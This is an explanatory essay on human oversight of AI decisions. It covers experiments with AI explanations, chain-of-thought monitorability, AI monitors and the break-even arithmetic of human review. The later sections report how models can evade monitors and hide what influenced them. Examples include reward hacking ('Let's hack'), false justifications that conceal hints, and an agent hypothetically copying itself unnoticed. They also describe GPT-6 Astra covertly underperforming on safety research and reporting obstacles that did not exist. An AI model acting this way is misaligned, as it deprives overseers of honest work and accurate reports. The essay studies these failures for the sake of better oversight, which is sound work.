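*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios, five without a recommendation and 12 with one. The researchers made up the recommendations, two good ones for every bad one, and presented them as the output of machine learning models. To score the clinicians' choices, five specialists rated 24 drugs for each patient as poor (0 points), fair (0.5) or best (1).

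The clinicians averaged 0.357 points without recommendations and 0.356 with them. Anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have averaged 0.667.

Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had a placebo explanation, which mentioned only that the system used the patient's diagnostic codes. A third set came with four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, and a fourth set came with specialists' rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

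| Explanation | Score with good advice | Score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Even with good advice, no type of explanation raised the clinicians' scores significantly above the 0.357 they achieved alone. Their lowest score, 0.262, came from bad advice with a list of features, and it was significantly below 0.357. Bad advice with no explanation lowered the score to 0.298, which was not significantly different from 0.262. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bad recommendations mislead clinicians, but much weaker evidence that explanations make this worse.

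The clinicians also had no track record to judge by, because Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model. Many ignored the advice. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians with greater familiarity also tended to be more confident and less accurate.

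Other early experiments were also discouraging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often fail to improve people's decisions beyond what they achieve with the AI's prediction alone. But explanations did improve people's decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival (Leichtmann and colleagues, 2024).

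### Explanations in fluent prose

Large language models (LLMs) can turn a list of factors into a paragraph that anyone can read. Marusich and colleagues report that when Martens and colleagues (2025) did this with SHAP attributions, general users found the prose more convincing than the attributions alone in 93% of cases. Users also understood the model's reasoning much better, but this did not affect whether their decisions agreed with the model's. The result is some evidence against Buijsman's defence of explanations, which attributes their poor results to a failure to produce understanding, but it is not decisive because agreeing with a model is different from being right.

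Marusich and colleagues tested whether such prose makes people more accurate. They recruited 320 people online to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Each participant judged 20 cases with the help of predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were right about three-quarters of the time for incomes and two-thirds for students. Some participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw explanations in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

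Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance occurred when the prediction was wrong, which Marusich and colleagues interpret as a loss of discernment.

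A shift in the criterion could produce the same pattern. In the lending example, the fluent explanation raised the reviewers' acceptance of wrong decisions by 15 percentage points and of right ones by only 2, although their d′ did not change. People can therefore accept many more wrong outputs without becoming worse at telling them from right ones.

### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on skin disease, with separate results for correct and incorrect AI predictions. In the experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles in photographs were harmless or were melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs, of which the AI system classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to the DHInsights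 article *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

Participants were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. They all saw the AI's prediction and, depending on their group, a confidence score, a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by an LLM. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

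| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how readily they led people to accept the AI's answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations reduced accuracy significantly more than the confidence score did.

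Written explanations did better overall because the AI was right in ten of the 12 cases. They did 4.8 points better than the confidence score when the AI was right and 6.5 points worse when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the confidence score for any system that was right less than about 58% of the time.

A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and the LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4V, wrote a justification for whatever the classifier predicted. Its text rarely described signs that were absent, but it often relied on criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. In one case the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A dermatologist might know that harmless moles can look like this, but most lay people would not. Lay participants also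 trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

### Screening new ideas

People can be too accepting of an AI system's rejections in particular. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether to advance or reject 48 early-stage innovations. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to an earlier working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024). The submissions came from a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose.

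Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those working alone to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written rationales to the recommendations increased this compliance but did not improve decisions.

Versions of the research differ on whether recommendations with rationales are better than no AI. In the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI outperformed the evaluators who worked alone. In a more recent version, only recommendations without rationales improved performance, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026). The rationales in this version led evaluators to reject substantially more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and discouraged them from overriding wrong recommendations.

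"Wrong" here means that the panel disagreed, since nobody yet knows which innovations will succeed. The concern about rejections still applies to lending, because a lender rarely learns that it refused someone who would have repaid.

Explanations can also make people more inclined to object. When explanations of an AI system's guesses about people's occupations highlighted words related to gender, participants overrode the guesses 4.5 percentage points more often, but no more accurately, as McCombs School of Business reported in *When Should Humans Override AI?*

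### When explanations make checking easier

Some explanations help people find errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) compared how different formats of LLM explanation affected the diagnoses of physicians, including radiologists, in a set of test cases. Physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the LLM's answer, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could account for the findings. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors.

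The steps probably helped because each made a claim that a physician could compare with the case. This would fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The amount of information cannot be the whole reason, because the differential diagnosis also gave physicians more than a bare answer and appears to have done slightly worse. A list of alternatives gives physicians other diagnoses to consider but leaves them most of the checking.

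The same idea helps explain the disappointing results. In the experiment with incomes and students, GPT-4o wrote its explanations from much the same facts that participants had, so the explanations gave them little new evidence. In the mole experiment, a lay person could read that a mole had an irregular border but could not judge whether this indicated cancer.

Explanations can also help reviewers use information that the system lacks, such as an applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job. If the explanation shows that a short time in the present job raised the estimated risk, the reviewer has a reason to discount that part of the estimate, whereas the new contract matters less if the risk came mainly from missed payments. With only the risk estimate, the reviewer could not tell which was the case.

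But people may not recognise the value of such explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. In a secondary experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented their private information and improved their decisions. Participants failed to think through how an explanation would change what they should do with the facts they already had.

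### The reviewer's expertise

Expertise should make it easier to check an AI's predictions, and the second experiment by Xu and colleagues seems to support this. They showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions and asked them for a diagnosis in their own words. Wrong AI predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them.

However, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The lay people started at 69.7% on an easier task with two possible answers. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the physicians' task. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right, which suggests that training gives some protection.

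A prediction with a confidence score raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference was not significant. The written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. This could help overseers even without a gain in accuracy, because those who know when they are unsure can ask a colleague or request more documents.

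Professionals in other experiments were less resistant. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. In the innovation experiment, AI rationales influenced subjective judgments at all levels of expertise, according to a conference paper from the project, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*

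An expert's ability to catch an error probably depends on whether they have independent grounds for judging the case at hand. An experienced loan officer can recognise a forged payslip, but experience may not help them much to decide whether an estimated default risk of 18% should have been 14%.

### Joint accuracy and error detection

Experimenters often ask whether explanations make a person and an AI more accurate together. In the antidepressant and skin experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the people using it.

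| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants (score out of 1) | 0.357 | 0.667 | 0.356 |
| Moles, lay people | 69.7% | 83.3% | 75.8% |
| Skin conditions, physicians | 11.5% | about 79% | about 33% |

Participants in all three tasks would have scored higher by accepting every AI recommendation. Under these conditions, an explanation that makes people accept more recommendations will tend to raise joint accuracy, even if they notice fewer errors. A researcher who measures joint accuracy may count this added deference as a success. If the AI were less accurate than the people using it, the same deference would lower joint accuracy and the explanation would look harmful.

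None of the three groups achieved what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people and AI together outperform either alone. In the experiment with incomes and students, though, 30% of the participants who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI, as were 31% of those given neutral explanations and between 22% and 24% of those given persuasive ones. The lower figures for persuasive explanations could be due to chance. Each participant judged only 20 cases, so some who beat the AI may have been lucky.

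People who are less accurate than an AI system can still improve its results if they make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of a disease were subtle, and worse when symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. A less accurate reviewer could therefore improve the results by overriding the AI only on unusual images. An explanation would be most useful if it helped the reviewer recognise those images.

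To test whether an explanation does this, researchers need to report separately how often people override the system when it is wrong and when it is right. These rates are harder to estimate for a reliable system because it makes few errors. Each lay person in the mole experiment saw only two wrong predictions, which is enough to compare large groups but too few to judge reliably how well any one person detects errors.

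Most participants also had little at stake and knew they were in an experiment, whereas a loan reviewer makes similar decisions for months. The two experiments with lay participants used LLMs that are now old. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough to the older ones that they do not expect a substantially different pattern of results, but they have not tested this with people.

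### Interfaces that prompt independent judgment

The EDPS recommends interfaces that stimulate the operator's critical thinking. One way to do this is to ask reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the system's output. Xu and colleagues tested this with lay people and physicians. Some participants judged each image alone, then revised their answer after seeing the AI's prediction. The others saw the prediction from the start and reconsidered after it disappeared. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups in either experiment.

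Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians decide before seeing the AI's prediction, because seeing it first generally increased the share of "deferential" participants, defined as those who were right only when the AI was right. The evidence for this is thin. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with written explanations. This amounts to about four people, since the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions.

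The definition also labels people as deferential when they simply find the task hard. Physicians who diagnose 11.5% of cases correctly on their own would get both of two cases wrong 78% of the time. If the AI was also wrong on both, these physicians would count as deferential even if they had ignored it.

Deciding first also takes time. If the lender's reviewers spent ten minutes independently assessing each application, 10,000 applications would take nearly 1,700 hours a month. The lender could instead do this only for the 1,000 applications from self-employed people, where the audit in the earlier example found most of the errors. That would take less than 170 hours.

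Uncertainty information is easier to provide than explanations. In an experiment published in 2024, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. An earlier experiment by members of the same team had found no such benefit from explanations. But uncertainty information does not reliably protect people from AI errors. Participants in the mole experiment who saw a confidence score still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

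Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested warnings for users of LLMs. According to a summary by Marusich and colleagues, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve people's judgment of when to rely on the LLM. Other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions.

An interface can make checking easier without giving people a reason to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as AI becomes more reliable. On average, one in 20 of the decisions the lender's reviewers look at is wrong. If the system made only 5 errors a month, that would fall to one in 2,000, and a reviewer who accepted everything would almost never be wrong.

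Incentives can also discourage people from looking at explanations. When bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, participants in Chan's study sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, apparently so they would not learn that the system penalised some borrowers for their race or sex. If a lender provided explanations on request, its reviewers could therefore seldom ask for them.

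How people divide their attention also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Many went through every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline grades or used what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points. Participants asked for interfaces that would help them understand what the system could do and how it made decisions.

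These reports describe how the work felt, and Faas and colleagues collected them to guide design. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each, so the time limit may have caused some of their frustration with checking everything.

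## Written reasoning of AI models as an explanation for overseers

In the mole experiment, an LLM wrote its explanation after another system had made the diagnosis. Reasoning models, a newer kind of LLM, write text called a chain of thought before they answer. It can include calculations, plans, doubts and abandoned attempts.

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring system with a reasoning model that reads each application and decides whether to approve it. Before refusing one, the model might write that the applicant's debts are high and the payslip is two years old. This looks like an ideal explanation for an overseer because it is in ordinary language and exists before the decision takes effect. The model also uses it to work out the answer, whereas a feature attribution only analyses a system from outside.

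### Legible, faithful and monitorable reasoning

A chain of thought is legible if a reader can follow it. Like other explanations, it is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. It is monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to predict or detect relevant properties of the model's behaviour. The reader, or monitor, may be a person or another AI model.

A model's written reasoning can leave out some of what influenced its decision and still show a monitor what they need to know. Suppose a lender forbids its model to consider postcodes, and the model writes, "Debts are high, and many people in this postcode default, so I will refuse." A spelling mistake in the application also influenced the model, and the reasoning doesn't mention it, but the reviewer still learns that the model broke the lender's rule.

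In another case, the model writes two clear paragraphs about debts and income. Both affected the decision, but the deciding factor was the postcode, which the text leaves out. The reasoning is legible and what it states is accurate, but it is useless to someone looking for the forbidden factor. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, cites earlier research that found models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because they omit key factors.

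### Why a model might have to write its reasoning down

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect that reading a model's reasoning will reveal misbehaviour. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations.

One reason a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can help overseers understand the model is that it has to write down intermediate steps when its reasoning is long enough. Nearly all leading LLMs use an architecture called the Transformer, which passes information through a series of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Results from a later layer can get back to an earlier one only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the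 chain of thought, much as most people have to write down intermediate results when they multiply two long numbers. People can usually understand this text because models learn from human writing to use words in the ordinary way, although nothing guarantees that they will.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A monitor can catch misbehaviour this way, but the habit could fade, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model is safe.

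The argument from necessity applies better to elaborate misbehaviour than to ordinary bias. An AI agent planning to copy itself to another computer unnoticed would probably need many reasoning steps. Refusing a loan because of a postcode takes hardly any reasoning, so the lender would have to rely on the model's tendency to mention such factors. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms always require difficult reasoning.

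### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a version with multiple-choice questions. The model first answers a question without the hint. The researchers then choose one of the other options at random and ask again, adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

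In April 2025, Anthropic tested how often AI models mention the hints they use to answer questions. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint on average in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

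Zaman and Srivastava object that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. They tested three small open models and found that, for some, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Their objection is a good reason not to read Anthropic's figures as the share of reasoning that is faithful. It matters less to an overseer who wants to know whether something improper influenced a decision, because the overseer still can't find the influence in the text.

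Tests with hints also use questions that a model can often answer without written reasoning, so they show more about what a model tends to write than about what it must write to complete a hard task. Korbak and colleagues made this criticism of existing faithfulness tests and called for direct measurements of monitorability.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, a monitor tries to work out something the testers already know about the model's behaviour.

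| Kind of test | What the testers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing about the task, such as adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a problem that has only a few valid solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task | Whether the result has that property |

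OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², the share of positive cases it flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it leaves alone. If a monitor flags 80% of the decisions in which the lender's model used a postcode and 2% of the others, its score is 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78. A monitor that flagged every decision would score 0, because it would leave no negative cases alone.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Scores varied with what the monitor was looking for, and were very low in a test of whether reasoning reveals sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them.

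OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power and may be slightly less capable, a trade-off that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The lender would have to choose between cheaper decisions and decisions that its staff could check more easily.

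Making models write more during training doesn't necessarily have the same benefit. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing a small open model to write longer responses during training reduced monitorability in most subject areas. Training on hard problems reduced it too. The study suggests that a model may use a hint on a problem it can't solve without writing out how it got to the answer. Harder problems therefore make reasoning easier to monitor only if the model can solve them by writing out the steps.

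An overseer also needs to know whether the written reasoning is readable and how much it leaves out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using an LLM to score both, as legibility and coverage. This is practical to repeat often, but a high score cannot establish that the reasoning led to the answer, even if it looks plausible and complete.

### How training can make reasoning read better and reveal less

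Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, making the reasoning look acceptable does not increase the reward.

Suppose the lender's developer also rewards reasoning that complies with the lender's policy, using an automated grader that deducts points when a chain of thought mentions a postcode. The model can avoid the penalty either by not using postcodes or by using them without mentioning them, and a grader that checks only the text cannot distinguish the two. After training, the explanations may look better to a reviewer but give less information about whether postcodes affected the decision.

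Users and regulators may want a model's written reasoning to be concise, polite and free of offensive remarks, but a monitor needs it to contain whatever influenced the model, including the parts that look bad. Publishing the reasoning could make this conflict worse. Korbak and colleagues note that users could then report problems, but developers would also be under pressure to make the text look safe. They don't recommend for or against publishing.

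OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by hiding chains of thought from the automated graders it uses in reinforcement learning. Graders accidentally saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent models, but OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

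Anthropic has made similar mistakes. While training Claude Mythos, it exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the system that calculates rewards, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

One drawback of hiding the reasoning from graders is that it rules out process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that process supervision might make models safer and might be the right choice even if it makes their reasoning harder to monitor.

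Indirect pressures on the reasoning also remain. The same parts of a model may generate both its reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to sound agreeable can change the reasoning. Limits on time or length reward models for writing less.

### The decline in late 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra was less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released, and its reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information.

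OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes much of the decline to brevity. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in others. In one test with health questions, OpenAI changed the task in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that appeared unrelated to the change. The loan explanation that mentions debts but not the postcode would be a similar case.

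Another measure is controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out what a monitor is looking for. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models struggled to follow such instructions. By September, Astra followed them in 60.9% of reasoning chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

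Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than before. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only 6-minute problems. These times are estimates of difficulty, and OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off. But the result weakens the argument from necessity, which applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without writing.

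Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI report behind that news story, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Recent models can sometimes avoid monitors under test conditions. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra does so better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the company's own safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

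OpenAI has investigated the causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better initial training and some architecture changes increase what a model can do without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's reasoning was not directly graded to any significant extent, so keeping the reasoning hidden from graders was not enough to prevent the decline.

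Model architecture may become a larger problem for overseers. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that can run information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could not see any of a model's reasoning steps.

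The Russian business magazine Инк reported that controllability and reasoning without text are only proxies for monitorability, and that some models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors in separate tests. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so a model can behave better while giving overseers less evidence of how it behaves.

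OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist when it worked on safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as improving AI capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, according to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misconduct. One of the researchers said that they had no evidence of a deliberate strategy. Comparing results across matched tasks revealed a pattern that a reader of individual transcripts would probably have missed.

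### AI models that read reasoning for people

People can't read all this text anyway. If the lender's model writes 2,000 words about each of its 10,000 monthly applications, staff reading 240 words a minute would need nearly 1,400 hours a month to read it all. The stored text would also contain applicants' personal data.

Developers therefore use other AI models as monitors. One advanced AI agent now typically checks another's actions and reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that if the monitor detects something suspicious, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review. OpenAI's internal monitors can page staff, who can then stop Astra's work.

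Suppose the lender's model improperly uses the postcode in 100 of its 10,000 decisions. The monitor that flags 80% of these and 2% of the rest would send staff 80 real cases and 198 false alarms. Staff could read all 278 in about 39 hours, but they would not see the 20 real cases that the monitor missed.

A monitor can be useful even if it is less capable than the model it watches. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, describes using the older GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of a more advanced model during training. GPT-4o was very effective at detecting cheating on programming tasks, and much better than a monitor given only actions and outputs. In OpenAI's later tests, larger monitors and those that reasoned for longer generally did better.

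But reading the reasoning can also make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account does not give the number of records or explain the result, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. The monitor may have accepted plausible justifications, much as people did in the experiments with written explanations. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports related research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

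Using a model to review the reasoning of another model from the same family adds the risk that both have the same blind spots. AISI could not fully avoid this risk, because OpenAI temporarily asked it to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Staff also have to interpret changes in the number of alerts. If the lender's model became less monitorable and the monitor's hit rate fell from 80% to 50%, they would receive 248 alerts instead of 278. They might conclude that the model had improved, even though it was using postcodes as often as before.

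In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the difference could be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. This probably does not explain all of it, since serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, is often visible in the actions alone. In OpenAI's other tests, monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. A developer can check a monitor by giving it cases of known misbehaviour, as OpenAI does with synthetic examples of the most severe kind.

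### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers get a second source of evidence from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. They might find that the lender's model represents an applicant's postcode even though its written reasoning mentions only debts. To establish that the postcode affected the decision, they would also have to alter that representation and see whether the decision changed.

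Interpretability methods could help an overseer decide whether to trust a chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues suggest checking whether the words that a monitor considers important also matter according to these methods. But in 2025 they judged that interpretability would need further research breakthroughs to become a reliable, practical tool for overseeing LLM agents.

Progress since then is easiest to see in tests with a known answer, where researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask others to find it. Jordan Taylor of AISI, giving a personal view in May 2026, wrote that techniques including examining a model's internals can usually find these goals if the model is aware of them. He also warned that oversight may get harder as models become more capable. A goal nobody planted could be harder to find, since investigators would not know what they were looking for or whether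 it existed.

OpenAI treats interpretability as a complement to reading chains of thought and is investigating activation-based monitors as an alternative. Its monitorability tests could compare chain-of-thought monitors with activation-based ones, because the tests measure how well a monitor predicts behaviour, whatever evidence it uses. In April 2026 OpenAI released data and code from the tests for other developers to use.

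Outsiders often can't see even the written reasoning. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for OpenAI, had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. A lender that bought a model from a provider on similar terms could examine the model's decisions but would have to rely on the provider to monitor its reasoning and internal workings.

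## How human review helps and harms robustness

A lender that cannot inspect its model's reasoning can still have people check the decisions, in case conditions arise that the developers did not prepare the model for. The argument for this fallback is that people can notice when conditions have changed, because they know things that are missing from the model's data, and that they make different mistakes from the model, so they will get some cases right that it gets wrong.

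Both claims are plausible. The EDPS describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky. Such scenes were rare in the system's training data, but a driver watching the road can tell that a truck is in the way without having seen such a scene before. At the lender, a reviewer who has heard that a local factory is closing can doubt an application from one of its workers, even if the payslips look as good as before. There is also some evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. In the skin disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, the AI did better than people on subtle signs and worse on atypical symptoms.

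But reviewers often miss failures they could have noticed, and they also reverse correct decisions. Whether review makes the lender more robust depends on how often each happens.

### The break-even rule

Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right decisions that they reverse. After review, the wrong decisions are the errors that reviewers missed plus the right decisions that they spoiled:

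error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if this is lower than *e*, which means that reviewers must correct more decisions than they spoil:

f < e·d / (1 − e)

For the lender, *e* is 5% and *d* is 40%, so *f* must be below about 2.1% for review to reduce errors. The reviewers reverse 3% of correct decisions, so the monthly total of errors rises from 500 to 585. They could reduce *f* by objecting less often, but they would also catch fewer errors.

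If a recession triples the system's error rate to 15%, the limit for *f* rises to about 7.1%, well above the same reviewers' *f*. They miss 900 errors and overturn 255 correct decisions, so review reduces total errors from 1,500 to 1,155.

The same people, with the same skill, therefore make the lender's decisions worse in ordinary times and better in a recession. They help when the system's error rate is above f/(d + f), which is about 7%. A lender could treat review as a kind of insurance that adds 85 wrong decisions in an ordinary month and prevents 345 in a recession month. On these numbers, review would reduce the total number of wrong decisions if at least one month in five were as bad as the recession.

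### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes only two possible outcomes, so reversing a wrong decision always produces a right one. This is true of approving or refusing a loan, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. In that case, *d* should count only the errors that reviewers turn into right answers. If half of the lender's 40% were such failed corrections, *d* would be 20% and the limit for *f* would fall to about 1.1%.

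It also counts every error equally. If correcting a wrong decision prevented twice as much harm as overturning a right one caused, the limit would double to 4.2%, and the lender's reviewers would do more good than harm even in ordinary times. This weighting might suit a cancer screening programme, since a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary test.

The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers keep their catch rate when conditions change. Reviewers who learned the job while few borrowers defaulted might overrate the same applicants that the system does. In the recession, reviewers who reverse 3% of right decisions must catch 17% of the wrong ones to break even. If their catch rate fell from 40% to 15%, applicants would receive 1,530 wrong decisions, slightly more than with no review.

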